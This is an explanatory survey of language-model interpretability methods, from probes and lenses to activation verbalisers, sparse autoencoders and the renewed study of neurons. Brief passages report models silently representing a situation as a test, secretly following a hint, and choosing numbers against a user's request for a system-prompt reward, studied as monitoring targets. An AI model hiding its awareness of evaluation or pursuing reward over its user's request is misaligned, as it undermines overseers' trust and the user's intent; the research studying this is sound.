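Projecting the probe's direction w = (1, 0) out of the activation h = (2, 1) leaves (0, 1), from which the probe can no longer detect the property. Another probe may still detect it along a different direction, so researchers can keep training probes and projecting out their directions until no linear probe works. If the model then gets much worse at predicting French words, it probably used the information, unless the projections also removed something else. If its predictions stay the same, it may have relied on a redundant copy of the information elsewhere.

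In a form of activation patching, researchers can also copy only the part of the activation along w from a French passage into an English one and see whether the output shifts towards French. Barez and colleagues consider probes most useful for suggesting hypotheses to test this way.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A probe requires labelled examples and a property chosen in advance. The logit lens requires neither, because it simply skips the layers after the activation h and applies the output matrix W_U:

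logits = W_U h

In a toy model with two-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of three tokens, the rows of the unembedding matrix W_U are (1, 0) for "urs", (0, 1) for "ley" and (−1, 0) for "was". Multiplying W_U by an intermediate activation of (2, 1) gives logits of 2, 1 and −2, which a softmax turns into probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%. Repeating the calculation at every layer shows how the prediction develops.

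The logit lens assumes that every layer represents information along the same directions as the output layer. Suppose an early layer stores the same information rotated by 90 degrees, as (−1, 2), and later layers add (3, −1) to produce (2, 1). Applied to the early layer, the logit lens would give "ley" a probability of about 71%, even though the activation contains what the model needs to predict "urs". Nora Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens worked poorly on some model families, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

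Their tuned lens learns a correction for each layer:

logits = W_U (A h + b)

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b until the result is as close as possible to the model's final prediction. In the toy example, A would turn (−1, 2) back into (2, 1).

However, this training rewards the lens for predicting the final answer from any clue in the activation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic compared several lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In the first third of the model, A had almost no effect, and the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because of b. Since b is the same for every input, the improvement did not come from any additional information in the activation.

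In later layers, the tuned lens tended to show the final answer rather than the steps leading to it. For example, to name the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, a model can first identify the planet as Mars. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model and mostly did not show "Mars". It therefore works well for finding how early one can predict the output, but poorly for finding the intermediate steps.

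### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find these steps. It estimates how a small change to an activation would affect what the model writes, either immediately or later in the text. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at the current position t and at later positions t′. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. Averaging it over positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer:

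J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t), for t′ ≥ t

probabilities = softmax[ W_U norm(J(l) h_l) ]

The averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from the use of the concept in one context. If J(l) were the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, the result would be the logit lens.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, explains why later positions matter. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" at the token "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. The review also explains why a Jacobian should work better than the tuned lens's fitted map. A fitted map picks up everything that usually accompanies basketball by the end of the network, including ideas that later layers have yet to compute. A Jacobian measures the effect of a very small change to the activation, which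 does not trigger that further processing.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts where an intermediate concept was known but appeared in neither the input nor the output. The J-lens recovered these concepts most reliably on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on multi-step questions and word associations, and substantially on foreign-language prompts, arithmetic, poetry and misspellings. The tuned lens was the least reliable. The order reversed for next-token prediction, where the tuned lens did best and the J-lens did worst.

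The J-lens also did well in causal tests. On multi-step questions, removing its direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction found by either of the other lenses. In another experiment, Claude chose a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, Claude answered "Rugby".

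They then split each concept's activation vector into a part built from a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's brought that concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. A probe could succeed by using only the remainder, which has little effect on what the model reports.

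The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the model. The reviewer expects it to miss some concepts and produce false positives, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The reviewer's team reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using just 25 prompts to compute the lens.

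A forum post on GPT-2, *J-Lens*, reports the opposite result. The logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested, even after the author refitted the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30. Too little data probably doesn't explain this, since ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other lenses on Claude. But GPT-2 is much smaller than Claude and may do less of the multi-step reasoning that the J-lens is supposed to reveal. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason to read J-lens results cautiously. It shows that the J-lens averages over expected future outputs, with the near future and a few concepts dominating the average, so the result is not a direct transcript of the model's reasoning.

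The *R-lens*, one of two revisions meant to reduce the noise, changes how the calculation passes backwards through normalisation and MLP layers so that fewer errors build up. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens first showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens at layer 14. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size. An early layer may therefore contain concepts that another lens can find, even if the J-lens shows only noise there.

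Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) include this change in their J++ lens, which they describe in *Circuits Updates* as an early result. The lens also groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group, and learns weights that mostly discard the groups with poor results. It combines the groups' Jacobians into one matrix per layer, so it works the same way as before. Finally, a filter removes spurious tokens. In their tests, the J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

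### Describing an activation in words

A list of tokens is often hard to interpret. Patchscopes, a method that Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues published in 2024, has a language model put the activation into words. Their example uses a sentence about "Amazon's former CEO":

1. Run the model on the sentence and save the activation at "CEO" from one layer.
2. Give the model a second prompt, "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?".
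3. Replace the activation at the question mark with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue the text.

The second prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, so the model should name whatever the inserted activation represents. If it continues with "Jeff Bezos", the activation seems to identify the man and not just the word "CEO". But the activation might encode only "former CEO of Amazon", and later layers could produce the name from that description. The model was also never trained to process activations inserted into unrelated prompts, and this mismatch can distort the result.

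LatentQA, by Alexander Pan and colleagues, deals with this distortion by training the describing model. The researchers give the target model an instruction, for example to reply with triumphant hubris, and save its activations. They then train the describing model to answer questions about those activations, such as how the assistant will respond. They know the right answers because they wrote the instruction.

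Activation oracles extend this training to classification tasks and to predicting the text around an activation. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model that receives a question and one activation vector for each token of the target's input. Fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so the study distinguishes what an activation represents from what the oracle can describe. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activation.

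Oracles also give vague or invented answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training data, supplied activations from more layers and changed how they inserted them into the oracle. These changes made the oracles much more convenient to use but only marginally more capable.

Natural language autoencoders need no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation h and another to reconstruct it from the description alone. The better the reconstruction ĥ, the higher the reward for the description. They measure quality as the fraction of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation:

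FVE = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The models first learn to summarise the text before the activation, which gives a score of about 0.3–0.4. Further training raises this to 0.6–0.8.

As reconstruction improved, the descriptions did better on five tests with known answers, although some gains were small. On a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, the score rose from 83% to 86%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning rather than in a private code shared by the two models.

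The descriptions still often contained false claims about the input, and further training did not make these much rarer. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the text's general theme rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

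### A report of the activation or a guess

Researchers disagree about whether these descriptions reveal anything about the target model. Activations preserve much of the input text, so the describing model could reconstruct that text and answer using what it learned about the world in its own training.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) compared two methods of describing activations, LatentQA and Patchscopes, with an ordinary copy of the model that saw the original text but no activations. Their benchmark asks for facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary copy and LatentQA each averaged 64%, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the ordinary copy averaged 68%, LatentQA 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

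Another test used a model trained to reconstruct the input from activations. On most of the tasks, answers based only on these reconstructions were about as good as LatentQA's. These results show that the benchmark doesn't separate reports about the target's knowledge from guesses based on the target's input, though they don't prove that the describers answer by reconstructing the input.

For a better test, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and hobbies, and controlled which model learned these facts. The table gives accuracy averaged over six attributes:

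| Target knows the facts | Describer knows the facts | LatentQA | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 24% | 35% |
| No | Yes | 27% | 37% |

Describers reported the facts correctly only if they had learned the facts themselves. Those describers did just as well when the target had not learned them, which strongly suggests that they were relying on what they had learned.

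The zeros are weaker evidence, because the activations may not have contained the facts in a readable form, in which case no describer could have reported them. Li and colleagues later trained a linear probe on a target's activations, using a version of the data with at most ten possible answers per attribute, and the probe's accuracy averaged only 25%. But a lack of readable facts does not explain why describers attributed facts to a target that had never learned them.

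*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a monitor with access to activations can outperform a transcript-only monitor only where the activations contain information missing from the input. Secrets that the target model learned during fine-tuning are therefore a good test. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) fine-tuned a secret word into models that never write it, so an oracle that names the word can't have copied it from the transcript.

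They also looked for ways to tell how far to trust an oracle's answer. When an auditor can list the possible words, the best method is to have the oracle score each word. For free-text answers, the best guide is how often 20 sampled answers agree.

Another approach is to separate reading the activation from answering questions about it. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), one model turns the activation into text without seeing the question, so a suggestive question cannot influence the text. Another model then answers from that text alone. Because the first model learns to reproduce the input, the method is better suited to finding what the activation retains of the input than what the target model has inferred from it. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) checks whether the source text supports each claim in a description,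 and separately whether the description helps predict information when the source is hidden. These checks matter because a description can be useful overall and still include invented details.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a model with the full input would probably do well on their five tests. Their stronger evidence comes from interventions. In one, Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

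Adding "mouse" might simply have made that word more likely, but a second experiment avoids this problem. Opus had been choosing even numbers, against the user's request, because the system prompt said they earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Opus choose odd numbers more often, even though the edit did not mention any new number.

Descriptions have also led researchers to a discovery they could confirm independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native English speaker, in one case before any obvious clue in the text. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

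The same researchers used descriptions to detect when Opus internally represented its situation as a test without saying so. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, but someone reading the transcripts might have guessed the same. Steering the model's internal representation of being tested gave more convincing evidence, because it changed the descriptions in the expected direction. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, so the prompt alone can't explain the difference.

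The token lenses need similar checks. In a comment under the review of the J-lens, a reader reports using the lens to detect whether a model had secretly followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple word-frequency baseline scored 0.690. This lead was smaller than the one the reader had required in advance to count the test as a success.

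## Listing the features in an activation: sparse autoencoders or neurons

Open-ended feature study tries to list everything an activation encodes, whereas probes look for a property chosen in advance. Researchers first have to decide what kind of item to list. From 2023, most chose the entries of a learned dictionary because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In autumn 2026, several groups reported that neurons are interpretable after all, which reopened the question.

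### Three features in two dimensions

The case for dictionaries rests on superposition, and a small example shows how that works. Suppose a network has two-dimensional activations but needs to represent three features: French text, computer code and recipes. It can give each one a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees to the others:

French = (1, 0)

code = (−0.5, 0.87)

recipes = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the directions of the active features. A later component reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction.

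| Active features | Activation | French reads | Code reads | Recipes reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| French and code | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only French is active, it reads as 1 and the other two read as −0.5. These false readings are called interference. A ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, removes them, so the network can store a third feature without error as long as only one is active. When French and code are both active, each reads as only 0.5, because each lowers the other's reading by 0.5. When all three are active, the directions cancel and the information is lost. The arrangement therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

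If the two coordinates are neurons, both are polysemantic, because the first responds to all three features and the second is positive for code and negative for recipes. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks that learned arrangements like this one when the features were sparse enough.

However, polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as Lecomte and colleagues found. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, yet the neurons still mixed features. They explain why using an example with one on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but splits its probability evenly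 among the other three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training a model to predict the next token can therefore favour a polysemantic neuron.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model does store features as overlapping directions, a sparse autoencoder may be able to recover them. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, save the activations from one place in it, and train a second, much simpler network to reconstruct them. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder adds up the features' directions:

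f = ReLU( W_e (x − b_d) + b_e )

x̂ = b_d + Σ f_i d_i

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

Here x is the activation, f_i is the strength of feature i, and d_i is its direction, a vector of length 1. Training adjusts the directions, the encoder's weights W_e, and the offsets b_d and b_e. The first term of the loss gets smaller as the reconstruction gets more accurate, and the second, the sparsity penalty, gets smaller as fewer features are used.

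The dictionary has more directions than the activation has dimensions, so without a preference for sparsity the problem would have no unique answer. In the example, a French strength of 1 and a code strength of 1 together produce the activation (0.5, 0.87). Strengths of 2 for French, 2 for code and 1 for recipes also produce it, because adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged. The sparsity penalty selects the first set, which uses only two features.

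Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations and focused on one with 4,096. One of the model's neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, whereas the dictionary had separate features for things like Arabic script and DNA sequences.

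They deliberately chose a weak encoder. Finding the sparsest exact decomposition is computationally hard, so a more powerful algorithm might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot read. But a weak encoder makes mistakes. In the three-feature example, no encoder of this form can output 1 for French both when it occurs alone and when it occurs with either of the other features. Its weights for French would have to be orthogonal to both the code and the recipe directions, and in a plane only the zero vector is orthogonal to both.

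The plain penalty causes a further error. If only French is active, with strength 1, and λ is 0.2, the loss is (1 − f)² + 0.2f. This is lowest at f = 0.9, so the autoencoder reports the feature as 10% too weak. Researchers want to limit the number of active features, but the penalty also discourages strong ones. In 2024, two variants largely replaced it:

- TopK, which Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied to language models, keeps the k largest feature strengths and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, and researchers choose the number of active features directly. The drawback is that a full stop gets as many features as a difficult word.
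- JumpReLU, from Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives each feature a learned threshold. Anything below the threshold becomes zero, and anything above it passes through unchanged. The loss penalises the number of active features, which can differ from token to token. Because a count changes in jumps, training has to use an approximate gradient near the threshold.

Both variants reconstructed activations more accurately than the plain penalty did with the same number of active features.

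### Labelling features and scoring the labels

An autoencoder produces directions, called features, that are numbered but not named. To label one, a person reads the passages on which it is most active and looks at the tokens whose logits it raises. Bricken and colleagues rated how well such explanations fit, on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis, while the median feature scored 12. This comparison was a major reason the field stopped using neurons as the unit of analysis.

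People cannot read the evidence for millions of features, so language models now do most of the labelling. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual procedure in 2023, for the neurons of GPT-2 XL:

1. GPT-4 reads passages with the neuron's activation marked at each token and writes a short description.
2. A simulator, which is another use of the language model, receives only the description and predicts the activation at each token of new text.
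3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons received a description that scored at least 0.8. In a cheaper test, called detection, a judge model reads the description and some passages and predicts which passages activate the neuron or feature. In 2024, Dami Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, made the descriptions cheaper to produce by fine-tuning open models to write them. They generated several candidates for each neuron, kept the one that scored best in simulation, and published descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

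A detection score depends on which passages the judge has to tell apart. A neuron that responds only to French cookery terms might get the label "French text", which would score well if the other passages were random English. Italian recipes and French legal documents would expose the mistake. The choice of text also affects the label. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that neurons in BERT, an early transformer, seemed to encode one simple concept in one dataset and a different one in another.

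### Where the dictionaries fail

The most basic measure of a dictionary is how much worse the model's predictions get when the reconstruction x̂ replaces the real activation x. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the residual stream at just one layer usually makes a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Gao and colleagues put the figure at about 10% of the compute for a dictionary of 16 million features trained on GPT-4. These conversions are rough, and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied to Bushnaq that the right scaling curve is hard to find. But the predictions do get worse, and studying features at several layers requires replacing several activations at once.

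Papers often made the error look small by reporting the "loss recovered", which compares inserting the autoencoder with setting the activation to zero. Zeroing the activation does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. For example, if a model's loss is 2.0 and rises to 2.2 with the autoencoder inserted and to 12 with the activation set to zero, the autoencoder recovers 98% of the loss.

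Some features in a dictionary never activate. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these dead features to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. In the dictionaries Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, the share of dead features rose with dictionary size, from about 2% of one million features to 35% of four million and 65% of 34 million. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead in large dictionaries trained without countermeasures, but only 7% in a 16-million-feature dictionary trained with countermeasures. Dead features waste compute but don't make the live ones wrong, and better training has made them much less common.

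The other failures are harder to fix. In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. The 512-feature dictionary from Bricken and colleagues had a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three, including one for digits and another for base64 that encoded ordinary characters. Either division is reasonable, so the number of features in the model depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

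Feature absorption makes a feature's label unreliable. David Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024 using features for the first letter of a word. A dictionary may have one feature for words that begin with "s" and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". But the autoencoder can get the same reconstruction with one active feature if it adds the "s" direction to the "short" feature and switches the general feature off for that word. The general feature then seems to mean "begins with s" but has exceptions that are hard to guess. Chanin and colleagues found absorption across hundreds of autoencoders. The sparsity objective rewards it, so a larger dictionary doesn't remove it.

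Dictionaries also differ between training runs. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,072 features on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. Only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. TopK autoencoders, which reconstruct activations better than those with the plain penalty, were less stable. The unshared features may still be real, if each run finds a different part of a larger set, but no single dictionary can be treated as the complete list. Researchers have also extracted readable features from transformers with random weights, and simple probes have often beaten autoencoders on practical tasks.

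### Whether every feature is a direction

A sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only as a sum of fixed directions, so it assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode features as directions in activation space. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread separates this hypothesis into two claims. The first is that each feature takes up a single dimension. The second is that features behave linearly, meaning that a stronger feature is a longer vector and two features together are the sum of their vectors. According to the note, the second claim is much more important. If some features needed two or three dimensions, most methods would still work with small changes, but if linearity failed, researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board".

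The first claim is false in some cases. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues grouped related autoencoder features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and found that the days of the week lay on a circle, as did the months. If Monday is day 0, day k sits at

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

Adding two days is then a rotation of about 103 degrees, and Monday follows Sunday on the circle. No single direction can represent this, because any line through the circle places some distant days close together. Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circular part of the activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. The answers changed as expected, which is good evidence that the models use the circle to calculate. A dictionary can still list all seven days as separate features, but the list omits the order that makes them useful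 for arithmetic.

Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a counterexample to the second claim in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep everything in a single vector. They trained some of these networks to read a short sequence and repeat it. The smallest networks reused the same directions for every position and distinguished the positions by size, roughly as if the first token had length 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. To read the second token, the network must first identify the first and subtract it, which Csordás and colleagues compare to peeling an onion. No fixed direction isolates the second token, so neither a linear probe nor a sparse autoencoder can separate it out. The result disproves the hypothesis as a statement about all neural networks. It is much weaker evidence about transformers, which keep a separate vector for every position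 and so have less need to pack a whole sequence into one. The larger recurrent networks in the same study also did use separate directions.

These results make it harder to say what a feature is. Rai and colleagues define a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input, so the day of the week is a feature whatever shape it takes in the activations. Bricken and colleagues work with a definition in which features are the basic directions that combine to form an activation, and the circle becomes two features or seven. They take no position on whether models are really composed of such directions or are just conveniently described by them. Bereska and Gavves require a feature to be a unit that cannot be divided further, but feature splitting shows how hard it is to know when to stop dividing. *Toy Models of Superposition* defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large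 network would reliably devote a neuron. Under that definition, the question of whether larger models have more readable neurons is close to central.

### The return to neurons

A model's own neurons avoid several problems with sparse autoencoders. They need no additional training, they reconstruct the MLP's output exactly, and they do not depend on the random seed used to train a second network. However, people may not be able to interpret them.

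In most recent models the neurons are gated, which changes what there is to read. Each one multiplies the input x by two learned vectors, g and u, and adds a fixed vector w to the residual stream:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

output = a w

SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to zero for negative inputs, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can have either sign, so when the gate is open, the neuron can add w in some contexts and −w in others. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles.

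Cammarata estimates in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% more have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and took part in the earlier research on InceptionV1 and automatic labels. The essay contrasts these figures with two from 2023: the median neuron's score of 0 in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, and the 1.7% of neurons that the OpenAI project could interpret by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the meaning of "interpretable" all changed between these studies, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of any one change.

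The essay also revisits the evidence that first turned the field against neurons. InceptionV1's neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars responds to a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay. Olah and colleagues' original example of superposition was a car feature spread over several dog neurons. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Olah in 2019, now writes that no later neuron uses the combination to recover the car feature. Almost none of the neurons in the original InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural improvements, keeping the size and data the same, and found 99–100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in the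 smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combinations of unrelated things.

Cammarata attributes the remaining polysemanticity mostly to "recursive generalization". A neuron that detects "iy" early in training may grow to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The two patterns seem unrelated in the trained neuron, but following its training shows how one led to the other.

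The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. When the neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active, the text may be about other voyages or about steam engines. Counting all of these as one job is defensible, but a stricter rater could count three. Cammarata acknowledges this, calls the audits preliminary, and advises against relying too heavily on the number.

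### Testing neurons by what they do

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rater's judgement with measurements. The paper also comes from Goodfire, and Cammarata is a co-author, so it is not an independent check on the essay. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts.

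Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons matter at once by setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each forward pass. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. A neuron had most of its influence when its activation was above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This supports Cammarata's emphasis on strong activations, since the weak ones that make a neuron look confusing have less effect on the output.

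They then traced which earlier neurons caused each strong activation and which later ones used it, and grouped the activations by these causes and uses into what they call modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one with a much larger causal effect than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Some neurons were genuinely polysemantic. Grouping activations this way avoids some arguments about whether two texts "mean" the same thing, because the model may use two inputs that look unrelated in the same way.

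AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model that saw only the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, because a description that gets only the general subject right is often enough. The harder simulation test replaced a neuron's real activations with simulated ones in the range where it was strongly active, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is difficult to do with a description that only fits the examples it came from.

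None of this shows that neurons are better than dictionaries, which would require a direct comparison. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made one at Transluce before the Goodfire work appeared. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that circuits built from neurons could be as sparse as circuits built from autoencoder features. They used the activations of the neurons themselves, an important difference from earlier comparisons, which had often used the MLP's output, after the layer has added all its neurons' vectors together. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. In a task that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps and could steer them to change the answer.

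Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, interpret neurons by their outputs rather than by the text that activates them. They used the J-lens to see which tokens each vector w favours, and checked their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is polysemantic, but in both cases it adds "John", a word missing from Transluce's description of it.

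Across their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. This does not rule out neurons that add one concept in one context and a different concept in another. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers can compare neurons from different parts of the model. In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons chosen using such readings steer a model about as well as trained methods do, which suggests that the readings identify real effects on the output.

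### How far the result reaches

The sparsity figure in the Goodfire paper comes from one model, and the anonymous or pseudonymous team inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster, so the number needed for each token rose:

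| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The count for Goodfire's own model also changes if it includes the shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched. With it included, inneratom-ai put the share of neurons kept under Goodfire's rule at about 18% instead of 7.8%. A better rule, which ranks all the neurons together, needed 12%.

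The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the text first. inneratom-ai had not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

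These counts show that an account of everything a large model does on one token would have to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each had a perfect label. They are consistent with the finding that about a hundred neurons can control subject-verb agreement, because a circuit for one behaviour can leave out everything else the model does, while the loss on ordinary text depends on all of it.

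The choice of text is another limit. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's results would hold on material unlike ordinary documents: patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, nonsense, rare tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. People most want explanations in these cases, which are also the least likely to resemble the text used to label a neuron. testingthewaters proposes this test and reports no failure, but Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on BERT gives the objection some support.

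Other critics think the debate about units misses the harder problem. In the news report on Cammarata's essay, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch and says it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. His figure is a judgement, not a measurement, but it concerns how much of a model's behaviour the labels explain, which the Goodfire percentages don't measure.

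Research on factual recall shows that a reader can know what each neuron contributes and still lack a short account of why their sum gives the right answer. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They traced the lookup to the MLPs in a few early layers and examined the individual neurons, but could not explain how those neurons worked together to produce the answer for about 1,500 athletes. More hopefully, Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in a fact generally represent concepts related to it, though they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get the fact wrong.

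### Readable units with unreadable connections

Even perfectly readable neurons would have to pass information through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition should occur in the stream, because compression is much more necessary there and superposition in the neurons as well would add too much interference. If this is right, Cammarata can be correct about neurons while superposition remains a problem for reading the connections between them.

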